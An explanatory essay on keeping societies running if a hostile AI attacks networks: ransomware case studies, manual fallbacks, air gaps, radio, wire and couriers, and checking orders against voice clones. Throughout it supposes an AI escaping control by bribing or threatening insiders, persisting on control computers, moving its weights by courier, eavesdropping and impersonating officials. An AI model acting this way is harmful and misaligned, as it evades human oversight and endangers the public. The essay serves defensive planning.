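The attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), began in March 2021, when an employee opened a spreadsheet. Eight weeks later, on May 14, criminals encrypted about 80 percent of the service's computer systems, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services. The HSE shut down its whole network to stop the spread, so staff at around 4,000 sites lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones at once. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned,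 describes how staff turned to pen and paper, mobile phones, fax machines and face-to-face meetings.

Cyberattacks stopped production at two manufacturers in September 2025, and only one restarted quickly by working manually. The Japanese brewer Asahi lost its ordering and shipping systems and stopped its breweries, although the attackers hadn't damaged the brewing equipment. Staff took orders by telephone, by fax and in person, and six breweries restarted within days. Jaguar Land Rover's British assembly lines stayed shut for about five weeks. A car factory needs thousands of different parts to arrive in the right order, and nobody could organize that on paper at short notice. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company's suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*.

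The table compares the damage. The Irish figures come from The Stack, the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), and a letter from the HSE to a member of parliament (2025). The recovery date for Jaguar Land Rover comes from The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

| Organization | Output during the disruption | How long it lasted | Cost |
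|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | Power back within about 6 hours | Months of switching by hand | No public total |
| Maersk, 2017 | About 80% of normal volume | 10 days to rebuild the main systems | $250–300 million |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Smelters near normal; shaped products about half in the first week | Several weeks | About $70 million |
| HSE, 2021 | 31 of 54 acute hospitals canceled services | 130 days | €102 million |
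| Asahi, 2025 | October sales about 90% of the previous year's for beer, 60% for soft drinks | About two months until online ordering resumed | Lost sales and late financial results |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No cars for about five weeks | Full recovery expected in January 2026 | £1.9 billion across the British economy |

These costs aren't strictly comparable. The Jaguar Land Rover figure includes losses at some 5,000 other businesses, and Maersk's 80 percent is a round number that its chairman gave at a conference. But the differences between the cases are too large for these problems to explain fully. Organizations kept going best when the physical work could continue and people had lost only the information that directed it.

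### What made manual work possible

The Ukrainian crews could restore power because the breakers at the substations could still be operated by hand. The crews also knew where the substations were and how to switch them safely. If a utility had removed the hand controls or most of the crews, its customers would have been without power for longer.

Some of Norsk Hydro's retired workers came back to help because they remembered how the plants had run before the computers. Ireland's health service (HSE) was short of people with this kind of experience. In *A resilient workforce*, Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 health workers in eight focus groups and found that many staff had never kept records on paper, so more experienced colleagues had to train them during the emergency. The attack had little effect on services that still used paper records; one participant called it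 "negligible." PwC agreed that these services were arguably the best prepared, but took this as a sign of how badly the HSE needed to modernize.

Paper forms are not much use without the information needed to fill them in. The backup systems in Irish hospitals held basic patient data for only the last 7 to 15 days. Clinics didn't know who was due to come in, so they posted notices online asking patients to phone first. PwC also found that the recovery teams couldn't start with the most important systems because nobody had listed them.

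Offline backups matter most when an organization has to rebuild its systems. NotPetya wiped nearly all of the roughly 150 servers that held the master record of Maersk's users and access rights. One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server in Ghana offline before the attack, and employees flew the data to Britain.

The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally, but it was also lucky, because the criminals posted a working decryption key for free six days after the attack. Even with the key, technicians had decrypted only 47 percent of the servers a month after the attack. A hostile AI would have no reason to hand over a key. PwC also notes that these attackers used simple methods and didn't try to destroy data on a large scale or target medical devices.

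### Machines with no manual mode

Some work could not be done on paper. Radiotherapy stopped at five Irish centers because the machines depend on computers for each patient's treatment plan. Many departments had also gone paperless, which *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* identifies as a particular weakness. Staff couldn't look up which patients to call. For the most urgent cases, doctors reconstructed very high doses from memory, and one told Moore and colleagues of still waking "at 4 in the morning in a cold sweat." Private hospitals took some patients, but in a national shutdown their machines would have been off too.

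X-ray machines still worked, but doctors couldn't see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. Some radiologists went back to printing film.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes less obvious dependencies. It collects 316 reported harms to patients, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. In these reports, electronic door locks kept staff from patients who needed lifesaving treatment, and paging systems, ward alarms and fetal monitors failed. The Reddit posts are anonymous and hard to check, but they cover problems hospitals have little incentive to publish. A planner could use them as a list of what to test.

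Nobody can run a mobile phone network, a chip factory or a card payment system by hand. Any substitute has to do part of the same job in a different way, as cash does for card payments.

### Deaths in hospitals under attack

The strongest study of deaths is *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay on 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It uses claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. Patients who were in the hospital when an attack began tended to be sicker than those who had already gone home, so directly comparing the two groups' death rates would be misleading. The researchers instead measured the difference in death rates between the groups at attacked hospitals, then subtracted the corresponding difference at hospitals that were operating normally.

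The attacks raised the share of these patients who died in the hospital by 0.77 percentage points, a relative increase of 21 percent, when the attacked hospitals are compared with others in the same state. That result is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The increase was 1.2 points, or 36 percent, when the comparison is with hospitals that criminals attacked later. The two estimates amount to roughly 8 to 12 extra deaths per thousand patients. In the final version, the increase is 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

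The rise in hospital deaths was larger, at 36 to 55 percent, in the 31 attacks that diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care. Among Black patients it was 62 to 73 percent. But McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in the hospital may have been so ill that they would otherwise have died soon after leaving.

*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* also links an attack to deaths. English hospitals that the WannaCry ransomware affected in May 2017 had a higher mortality index for that year. But a disruption of about a week seems unlikely to have changed a whole year's index much, and hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems.

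Nearby hospitals limit the harm to patients. McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week, and that nearby hospitals took in nearly all of the emergency patients without a measurable rise in deaths. But the extra patients strained those hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied 19,857 visits to two emergency departments before, during and after a month-long attack on hospitals nearby. They found that more ambulances arrived, patients waited longer, and more of them left without seeing a doctor.

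Straw and colleagues report a much worse result for people whose hearts stopped outside a hospital. At hospitals next to an attacked one, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. There were few such patients, so the true drop could be far smaller. Still, if every hospital in a region lost its computers at once, they could not send patients to a neighbor, and the American estimates would probably be too low.

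### What an air gap stops

An air-gapped computer isn't connected to any network, so outsiders can't log in to it remotely, malware like NotPetya can't spread to it by itself, and nobody can send stolen files out of it over the internet. A hostile AI running elsewhere couldn't send it commands in real time.

People still have to carry software updates, designs and results across the gap. In 2008, an infected flash drive brought malicious software into the US military's classified networks. The Pentagon temporarily banned flash drives and spent more than a year cleaning up. Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because an isolated computer will still run a corrupted update once somebody installs it.

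Stuxnet, the best-known example, probably reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz on removable drives carried by contractors whose computers it had infected. It is thought to have ruined about 1,000 centrifuges by changing their speed. Meanwhile, it showed the operators normal readings. The air gap had a second drawback, because people who believed the machines were isolated had little reason to doubt their screens. A gauge with no link to the control computers might have exposed the problem.

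Insiders can also carry data out across an air gap. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, copied a large number of secret files from networks that had no connection to the public internet. A hostile AI could try to persuade, pay or threaten someone with the same kind of access. An air gap forces an attacker to work through people and physical objects, which is slower and riskier than attacking over a network, but the organization still has to supervise its people and search what they carry in and out.

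### Choosing paper in advance

About a month after Snowden's first disclosures, the newspaper Izvestia reported that Russia's Federal Protective Service, which guards the country's leaders, wanted to buy 20 electric typewriters for about 486,000 rubles, then around $15,000. Typewriters keep no files to copy, and each one leaves slightly different marks, so investigators can trace a leaked page to the machine that typed it.

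Even typewriters can be bugged. In 1984, American inspectors found Soviet listening devices inside 16 IBM electric typewriters from US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad. They had been transmitting what the typists wrote.

Elections are a larger example. The Netherlands returned to paper ballots and pencils in 2008 after campaigners showed that its voting machines were easy to tamper with. Most American voters now mark or print a paper ballot that a machine then counts, so officials can check the machine's count afterward. In November 2020, election workers in Georgia recounted about 5 million presidential votes by hand in less than a week. Using paper this way slows counting very little in ordinary times, because people count by hand only when they doubt the computer.

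In October 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to keep their emergency plans on paper or offline, including instructions for how teams would communicate without work email. Ransomware would encrypt a plan stored only on the company's network along with everything else. The BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told* reports that the center had dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks that year, up from 89 the year before. Claridge (2025) notes in *UK Government sends letter to businesses warning of cyber security threats* that ministers wrote to the heads of large companies with similar advice.

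### Safeguards that don't use software

Nobody can put a hand valve and a trained operator behind every computer in a country. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, has a method for choosing where they matter most, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It has four steps:

1. Managers and engineers decide which few events would do the organization intolerable harm, such as wrecking a generator that takes a year or more to replace.
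2. They trace every system, supplier and person that such an event would involve.
3. They work out how a skilled attacker who was already inside the network could cause it.
4. They change the equipment or the procedure so that the attack can't succeed, preferably with something that has no software in it.

The last step might produce a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, a switch that only someone standing beside it can turn, or a relay with a fixed time delay. None of these has to detect an attack to work. The valve opens at its set pressure whether the cause is a worn part, a criminal or an AI far more capable than the engineers who installed it. This makes the method unusually well suited to an enemy whose abilities nobody can predict. But it depends on people thinking of the right disasters in the first step, and a clever opponent might find one they missed.

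American advice has also moved toward planning for long isolation. On May 5, 2026, CISA launched the CI Fortify initiative for critical infrastructure operators. CISA asks them to prepare for a conflict in which attackers target their control systems while communications are failing, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). TechInformed reports that operators should plan to run in isolation for weeks to months, and assume that the internet, telephones and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers already have some access. The American Hospital Association (2026), which welcomed the guidance, says it covers practicing the switch to manual systems in case isolation fails.

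A more detailed guide followed in July from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), with CISA among its partners. An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the essential service. It then asks its most important customers, such as hospitals or military bases, how much power or water they need, and maps every connection to the vital systems. The guide's example is an imaginary electricity company that disconnects in five stages:

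1. It blocks staff who work from home from reaching the control systems.
2. It blocks remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts all links between the control systems and its business networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company should decide beforehand what will trigger each stage and keep a printed copy of the plan. It should also test all its vital systems together, because testing them one at a time may not reveal what they share. Batteries, generators and cooling must also be unreachable from the disconnected networks.

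Isolated systems stop receiving security updates, and staff start carrying data across on removable drives. The guide warns that even the computers that check those drives for malicious code, known as "sheep dips," may be out of date. It says complete physical isolation may not be feasible for some widely scattered networks, such as those that depend on a telephone company's cables, and recommends strong encryption for those links. Operators that can't isolate their vital systems should also be able to rebuild them quickly.

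All this assumes that unplugging the cables would shut the hostile AI out. If a copy of the AI, or a program it had written, was already on a control computer, unplugging that computer would cut it off from the AI's other copies but leave it in control of the pumps. The operators would then need the hand controls as well.

### The price in time and staff

Manual work creates a backlog that can outlast the emergency. If people working by hand manage a fraction *f* of normal output for *T* days, they fall behind by:

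(1 − *f*) × *T* days of normal work

Maersk would have fallen two days behind by running at 80 percent of normal for ten days, and could have caught up in 20 days with 10 percent extra capacity. A laboratory that ran at half speed for the HSE's 130 days would be 65 days behind and, with the same 10 percent extra, would need 650 days to catch up. Some of that work would no longer be worth doing, which would shorten the catch-up, but a shutdown to contain an AI might last longer than 130 days.

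Keeping up full output at half speed would take twice the staff. In Ireland, the existing staff made up much of the difference, some by working more than 16 hours a day. Those in the focus groups found the attack more stressful than the whole pandemic up to then. When the systems returned, employees had to type the paper records into them. The HSE couldn't tell the state auditor how much staff time this had taken, so the official totals leave out one of the main costs of working on paper.

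Paper also causes mistakes. The auditor notes that staff may have left out information because no computer prompted them for it. But nobody can alter a million paper files from another country or encrypt them all in one night.

It makes sense for most organizations to keep using computers but regularly practice working on paper. An office that worked by hand one day every three months, at half its usual speed, would lose two days of output a year, or less than 1 percent. New employees would also learn to use the paper forms before they needed them.

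## Communications that work without digital networks

An office that has gone back to paper still has to reach other offices. Its clerks can't order fuel for a hospital if the telephones and email are off, or if they suspect that a hostile AI is reading everything they send. Older methods could carry some of these messages. Soldiers in Ukraine use several of them every day, and American radio volunteers have timed others in exercises.

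### Shortwave radio

Shortwave radio uses frequencies from 3 to 30 megahertz. Sunlight knocks electrons off atoms in the upper atmosphere, creating layers that bend shortwave signals back to the ground. Two stations can therefore communicate across an ocean without a cable or satellite. *Wideband HF Skywave Propagation* (Weber, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the most useful layer, above about 150 kilometers, lasts through the night. A lower layer forms only by day and absorbs part of the signal.

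A signal sent straight up comes back only if its frequency is below a limit, *f*₀, that changes with the time of day, the season and the sun's activity. A signal sent at a slant can use higher frequencies, up to:

*f*max = *f*₀ ÷ sin *θ*, where *θ* is the signal's angle above the horizon

If *f*₀ is 6 megahertz, a signal sent at 30 degrees above the horizon can use frequencies up to 12 megahertz. If the layer is 300 kilometers up, that signal lands roughly 1,000 kilometers away, while one sent at 70 degrees lands about 220 kilometers away. Operators get steep angles by hanging a wire antenna low over the ground. The signal then covers everything within a few hundred kilometers, including valleys that hills would cut off from ordinary radio.

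A basic station needs a 100-watt radio, a car battery, some wire and a person who knows which frequency to try. Even a good operator can fail to get through in poor conditions. A solar flare can black out shortwave on the daylight side of Earth for minutes or hours. When Hurricane Isaias approached Florida in October 2026, volunteers had to run their storm network on two bands at once because one was unreliable, according to *Radio Amateurs Prepare for Hurricane Isaias* (2026) by ARRL, the American association for amateur radio.

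Operators can send speech, Morse code or data. Weber and colleagues give 4,800 bits a second as the limit for a standard channel and 120,000 for a newer, wider one, compared with more than 600 million for modern Wi-Fi. Unlike speech and Morse, data needs a modem and usually a computer, which the AI might have compromised.

### Wire, messengers and signals

Field telephones and manual switchboards work without software. A telephone's battery sends current through a microphone and down a pair of wires, and the earpiece at the far end turns the changes in current back into speech. Turning a crank rings the other telephone's bell. One line works over a few tens of kilometers, and a switchboard operator can connect several lines by plugging in cords.

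Messengers can travel on foot, or by vehicle if they have fuel and passable roads. They can carry paper or memory cards, though only the memory cards can infect a computer.

Navies still train sailors to flash Morse code with signal lamps to ships they can see, usually at ten words a minute or less. Flags work at shorter distances and only in daylight. On land, a chain of hilltop stations could pass messages across a country, but every station adds delay, and fog stops the whole chain.

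A siren gives one or two signals to everyone within about a kilometer, and people have to know beforehand what to do. Broadcast radio can then give them details. An FM station typically reaches 50 to 100 kilometers and a powerful AM station several hundred. A cheap receiver runs for days on batteries, or for several minutes after a minute of cranking. During the Spanish blackout of April 2025, people gathered around battery radios in the street, and shops sold out of them.

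### Why both armies in Ukraine went back to wire

Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, a Ukrainian lieutenant told Coffee or Die, an American magazine about military life, that the army had never stopped using "analog, primitive means of communication." The army kept the TA-57, a Soviet field telephone, and planned to use motorcycle couriers if Russia jammed its radios. Russia did jam them, and Ukrainian units switched to runners and drivers. RAND analyst Johnson writes in *Forget cutting edge, mismatched powers like Ukraine should look to the past* that the jamming also disrupted Russia's own command so badly that Russia eased it after the first week.

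Radios can be jammed, and they also show the enemy where their users are. The BBC's *Ukraine war* describes a Ukrainian mortar team in 2023 that picked up a wind-up telephone before every shot because Russian equipment could detect mobile phones and radios. In *Meatgrinder*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, Watling and Reynolds (2023) estimate that Russian artillery fired on a position 20 to 30 minutes after electronic warfare crews detected it.

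Russia laid wire because Ukrainian guided rockets drove its headquarters more than 120 kilometers back from the front in July 2022. Watling and Reynolds found that the Russians reconnected the headquarters by taking over the Ukrainian civilian telephone network in occupied areas and running cable along the ground to its nearest point. Brigades often linked their battalions by field cable within 24 hours of setting up. Below battalion level, Russian troops mostly used radio, often without encryption.

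Many Russian units later switched from these methods to satellite internet and messaging apps. In February 2026, SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Ukraine hadn't registered, and the Russian government slowed down the messaging app Telegram. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s occupiers had a 60-second Telegram kill chain* reports that Russian military bloggers complained that passing on target information now took hours instead of minutes. A Ukrainian officer told Post (2026), in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*, that Russian drone pilots had gone back to radio, "and I can intercept those messages." But Russia didn't collapse, and CEPA's *Sound of Silence* puts Ukraine's gains at hundreds of square kilometers, less than 0.1 percent of the country.

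Russian troops also turned to fiber-optic cable, which carries data as well as speech. Phoenix TV's *直击俄军通讯兵作战日常* (2026) follows a Russian signal unit that had laid tens of thousands of kilometers of it over several years. The unit's squad leader said that more than 90 percent of front-line companies used fiber, a figure that nobody outside the army can check. The report also shows that soldiers have to walk along the line to find each break, studying the grass and bushes for signs that someone has been there recently.

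Wired telephones are useful to civilians too. In Crimea, where the war keeps interrupting mobile service, the Russian authorities have installed public landlines so that residents can call for help, according to Reuters' *As war disrupts mobile networks, pay phones return to Crimea* (2026).

### What radio exercises have measured

The US government's shortwave network, SHARES (Shared Resources), uses radios that agencies, utilities and relief organizations already own. CISA's *SHAred RESources (SHARES) High Frequency (HF) Radio Program* lists more than 3,290 stations, over 590 organizations and about 200 channels. A station that receives a message keeps relaying it until another can deliver it. According to CISA's *SHARES FAQs*, members practice every Wednesday and don't need an operator's license.

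A 2022 exercise by the US disaster agency simulated conditions fairly close to a war with a hostile AI (FEMA, 2022). Participants imagined cyberattacks on Charlotte, Dallas, Miami and Little Rock and reported outages by radio email, over both SHARES and amateur stations. ARRL's *Department of Defense Interoperability Communication Exercise Deemed a Success* describes a military drill without normal communications, in which planners asked amateur operators for the condition of all 3,143 US counties. In another drill, the army's volunteer radio operators delivered 94 formal messages, according to the U.S. Army's *Communication is Key as MARS Auxiliarists Refine Skills*.

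The best measurements come from a June 2016 exercise in which FEMA asked amateur radio operators to carry messages, by radio alone, from a simulated earthquake zone in the Pacific Northwest and Alaska to its headquarters in Washington, D.C. Most of the 181 prepared messages were random groups of five letters, so operators couldn't guess a letter they had missed. *National Traffic System Performance* (Wades, 2016) gives the results.

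| Method | Average delivery time | Range | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse, across the country | 30.5 minutes | 1 to 110 minutes | 15 in 10,220 characters |
| Automatic digital stations, across the country | 82 minutes | 26 to 147 minutes | 16 in 7,008 characters |
| Digital stations within Alaska | 5 minutes | 1 to 11 minutes | None |

Both long-distance methods were better than 99.7 percent accurate. Unsettled conditions in the upper atmosphere slowed the digital stations, and their average time would be longer if Wades had counted messages that took over two and a half hours. Operators could have used speech but never did, because conditions were too poor. Morse concentrates the transmitter's power in a very narrow band, so a trained operator can hear it through noise that would make speech unintelligible.

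The comparison is a little unfair to the digital network, which ran in its everyday configuration, with low power and simple antennas. The load was also light. Wades warns that running around the clock would have taken more operators, and that nobody had exercised the system nationally for at least four decades.

Ohio State Defense Force's *Furor Borealis* records 284 message relays during a storm in January 2026, with 21 stations and 115 operator-hours over just more than 13 hours on the air. That is about 2.5 relays per operator-hour. At that rate, 10,000 relays a day would require about 500 people working eight-hour shifts, though busier operators would probably work faster.

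### What Europe has revived

European governments have begun preparing households for the loss of their phones. In March 2025 the European Commission urged people to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. That November the Dutch government began sending all 8.5 million households a booklet that lists a battery-powered or hand-crank radio among the supplies to keep. Sweden had sent similar advice a year earlier. Estonia has put up more than 100 sirens in its larger towns, and Germany has been paying for new ones since the floods of 2021, when many people received no warning.

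The receivers are of little use without transmitters. Germany and France shut down most of their AM stations years ago to save money, so national broadcasts there now depend on many smaller transmitters and the digital links that feed them. A country that wanted to reach everyone during a network shutdown might need to bring back some of its large AM transmitters.

### How much a message can carry

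Morse at 20 words a minute, with five letters to a word, is 100 letters a minute. Choosing one letter out of 26 conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so:

100 × 4.7 ÷ 60 ≈ 8 bits per second

Compare that with a motorcyclist who takes one hour to ride 50 kilometers. A bag holding 100 pages of 500 words contains 50,000 words, which a Morse operator would need almost 42 hours to send. The rider therefore delivers about 330 bits a second. With a one-terabyte memory card, the rate is:

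8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 2.2 billion bits per second

The Morse operator would need about 32,000 years to send the contents of the same card. But a 50-word order takes two and a half minutes in Morse and an hour by motorcycle. On this journey, Morse is faster for any message under 1,200 words.

| Method | Range | Capacity | Delay | Interception | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
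| Shortwave, Morse | A few hundred to thousands of km | About 20 words a minute | Minutes per relay | Very easy | Possible, but Morse gets through more than speech does |
| Shortwave, data | Same | 4,800 to 120,000 bits a second | Seconds to hours | Easy to receive, hard to read with good encryption | Easier than Morse |
| Field telephone | Tens of km per line | Speech | None | Someone has to reach the wire | Impossible, but anyone can cut it |
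| Messenger with paper | Wherever roads go | 50,000 words in a bag | About an hour per 50 km | Someone has to stop or bribe the messenger | Impossible, but roads can close |
| Messenger with memory card | Same | A terabyte or more | Same | Same | Same |
| Lamp or flags | As far as people can see | About 10 words a minute | None, plus relays | Easy for anyone in view | Fog or smoke |
| Siren | About 1 km | One or two signals | None | Public by design | Hard to drown out, easier to trigger falsely |
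| Broadcast radio | 50 km to several hundred | Speech, one way | None | Public by design | Easy in one town, hard over a region |

### An enemy that can listen to everything

Radio operators should assume that a hostile AI hears them. *Open Range Pitch Tracking for Carrier Frequency Difference Estimation* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers in Paderborn transmitted speech by shortwave, and receivers at amateur stations across Europe sent the recordings back over the internet for a computer to analyze. Many such receivers are open to the public. An AI could monitor them all and transcribe every conversation they pick up, which no human intelligence service has the staff to do. Shutting down the internet would cut the AI off from most of these receivers.

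Code words wouldn't help for long. The title of Kullab (2024), *Ukraine decodes Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’ chatter to save lives*, suggests that Ukrainian listeners have worked out what Russian soldiers mean by such words. Encryption is much better, but it can fail if the enemy captures a radio. Watling and Reynolds report that Russians apparently read Ukrainian radio traffic with 256-bit encryption almost as fast as the troops spoke. Nobody is known to be able to break a sound cipher of that strength by calculation, so a captured radio or a badly managed key is a likelier explanation. In 2026, Ukrainian scouts used one captured Russian radio to gather intelligence for four days, according to Stanovych (2026), *Ukrainian scouts used a captured Russian soldier’s radio to gather intelligence*.

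An AI could also find the transmitter. Several receivers can locate a shortwave station by comparing the signals they receive, and *HF Single-Station Localization via Multimode Ray Tracing and Time-Frequency Information Fusion* (2026) describes how one receiver can do it using the angle of the incoming signal and a model of the upper atmosphere. The location matters most if the AI has drones to send there. An AI that exists only on rented servers would need human helpers to act on the location, and it would have few transmitters for jamming unless it took over someone else's.

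Imitation needs much less equipment. In April 2017 someone set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens at night by sending a false radio signal. In August 2023 saboteurs in Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting the railway's unprotected emergency stop signal. An AI could also convincingly imitate a mayor's or general's voice, so defenders would need a way to prove who sent each message.

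Wire avoids most of these dangers. Armies in the First World War overheard enemy telephones through currents leaking into the ground, but only from nearby, so the Ukrainian mortar crew exaggerated only slightly in calling wire impossible to listen in on. Shells and vehicles cause most wire breaks in Ukraine, so wire should last longer against an AI that has no army.

Wires are also safest when they run directly between telephones or to a manual switchboard. Using the civilian network as a shortcut, as the Russians did, would be a mistake here because modern telephone exchanges are computers. The Crimean telephones have the same weakness.

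Messengers are hard to reach over a network, but an AI with access to street cameras could follow them, and it could try to bribe them. It could also hire its own messengers. The weights of the Kimi K3 model fit on a two-terabyte card, and a motorcyclist would carry them 50 kilometers in less time than a one-gigabit internet connection would take to send them. Copying the same file over the widest shortwave channel that Weber and colleagues describe in use would take more than three years, but sending orders to a copy already in place would take seconds.

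### What governments and armies could still do

A daily report of 50 words from each of America's 3,143 counties would total about 157,000 words, or 131 hours of Morse. Ten channels could carry that in 13 hours, so SHARES could handle it and leave most of its channels free for replies. Orders to close a bridge, requests for insulin, casualty counts and fuel allocations would fit too, if people kept them short. News and safety instructions would also fit, because a broadcaster has to send them only once.

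Morse would be too slow for paying pensions. Around 70 million Americans receive Social Security, and sending ten words for each would take 200 Morse channels about four months. But the whole list would fit on a cheap memory card, so couriers could take it to local offices every month. Tax files and medical records could travel the same way. Card payments can't, because a shop needs an answer while the customer is waiting. A ten-megabyte scan takes more than four and a half hours to send over a standard shortwave channel, which is too long for a surgeon to wait.

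Armies could still order attacks, call for artillery and warn of air raids by telephone. Britain tracked German bombers in 1940 with observers who phoned in what they saw. Sending live drone video or satellite images to the front requires fiber or a fast radio link. Commanders who lost the video and images would have to let junior officers act on their own judgment, which is called mission command. CEPA regards mission command as the only dependable answer to a complete loss of communications and thinks the Russian army still hasn't mastered it. Mission command takes years of training, and an army that had relied on constant video from the front would be starting that training late.

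## How to tell that an order or a person is genuine

A county official who gets a radio message ordering the release of the local fuel reserve has to decide whether to obey it, because a hostile AI could have sent it. The AI could also telephone in the governor's voice, appear on video with the governor's face, or write in the governor's style after reading a few years of email. If it had broken the cipher that protects the official's messages, correct encryption would not show that an order was genuine. If officials refused every order they weren't sure of, the AI could paralyze a government by making them doubt genuine orders. The defenders therefore need a test that distinguishes genuine orders from forged ones.

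### Impostors who have already succeeded

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer. He was suspicious at first, but then he joined a video call with the officer and several colleagues. Police quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said the thieves had faked everyone else on the call using public video and audio. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reports. Fortune (2024) puts the total at $25.6 million. Arup said none of its internal systems were compromised.

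Impostors have also posed as senior American officials. In mid-June 2025, someone opened a Signal account in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) reports that the impostor left AI-generated voice and text messages for at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The State Department warned all embassies, according to Fortune (2025). A month before the Rubio messages, according to ASIS International, someone had used the phone contacts of the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to call and message legislators.

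The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* traces the impersonation back to at least 2023. The impostors asked for money, copies of passports, login codes and introductions to other people. A stolen contact list can make the next impersonation easier, because it shows whom the victim trusts.

The thefts have continued. In February 2026, the chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the head of its parent company, asking for urgent help with an overseas deal. A call in the cloned voice of a well-known lawyer then confirmed the request. The chairman had his staff send €95 million abroad, and the bank later recovered more than half, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran,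 2026) describes a fake prime minister of Singapore who joined a Zoom call and helped to steal $3.8 million. In another case, a false name on WhatsApp was enough to cause a loss of $36.3 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026).

Few people report the impersonation attempts they ignored, so we can't tell from these cases how often impersonation works. In the Fideuram case, the lawyer's call to the chairman looked like independent confirmation, but the thieves had arranged it. A second opinion is useful only if the person checking chooses whom to ask and how to reach them. The FBI therefore advises people to find the supposed caller's number independently and call back. That works against ordinary criminals, but a hostile AI that controlled the telephone exchange could answer the call itself.

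### How well people recognize a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with a commercial service that needed only short samples. Listeners who heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker thought they were the same person about 80 percent of the time. Another group, asked whether single clips were real or AI-generated, correctly identified about 67 percent of the real voices and 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

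The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), tested 1,768 players of an online listening game with real voices and fakes from 138 speech systems. The players spotted 71.2 percent of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game. But they were more suspicious of real voices than players in 2021, accepting only 64.1 percent of them, down from 72.7 percent.

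For a government at war, this means that many genuine orders would be doubted. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 calls to an official are fake and the official does as well as those players:

- Fakes the official suspects: 10 × 0.712 ≈ 7
- Real calls the official suspects: 990 × 0.359 ≈ 355

About 98 percent of the official's suspicions would be wrong, and three fakes would still get through.

Other studies disagree about how poorly listeners detect AI voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did significantly better than chance. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) found only 37.5 percent accuracy on imitation scam calls, but it tested just 22 people. Knowing the speaker may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*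 (2026) cites an experiment in which people identified a clone of a familiar professor's voice only 37 percent of the time.

Training doesn't look like a solution either. The accuracy of Müller and Choong's players rose from 67 to 71 percent with practice, then stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain activity but not their accuracy. Müller and Choong's detection software scored 94.5 percent, but they warn that such programs often fail on speech from new systems. A hostile AI could use one of these. The safest assumption is that a familiar voice or face doesn't prove who someone is.

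### Ciphers that are only hard to break

Encryption can replace the voice as proof, because only someone with the right key can produce a message that decrypts properly. An attacker with enough time could break most encryption in use, but every known method would take far too long. One version of AES, a common cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Suppose 20 million H100 chips, roughly the lower estimate of the world's AI computing capacity, could each test 10¹⁵ keys a second, much faster than they really can. Trying every key would still take about 540 million years.

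A hostile AI would therefore look for a shortcut. Nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use lacks one. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed, and AI systems are now trying too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither finding affected any system in use.

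On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the US government and are moving their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027.

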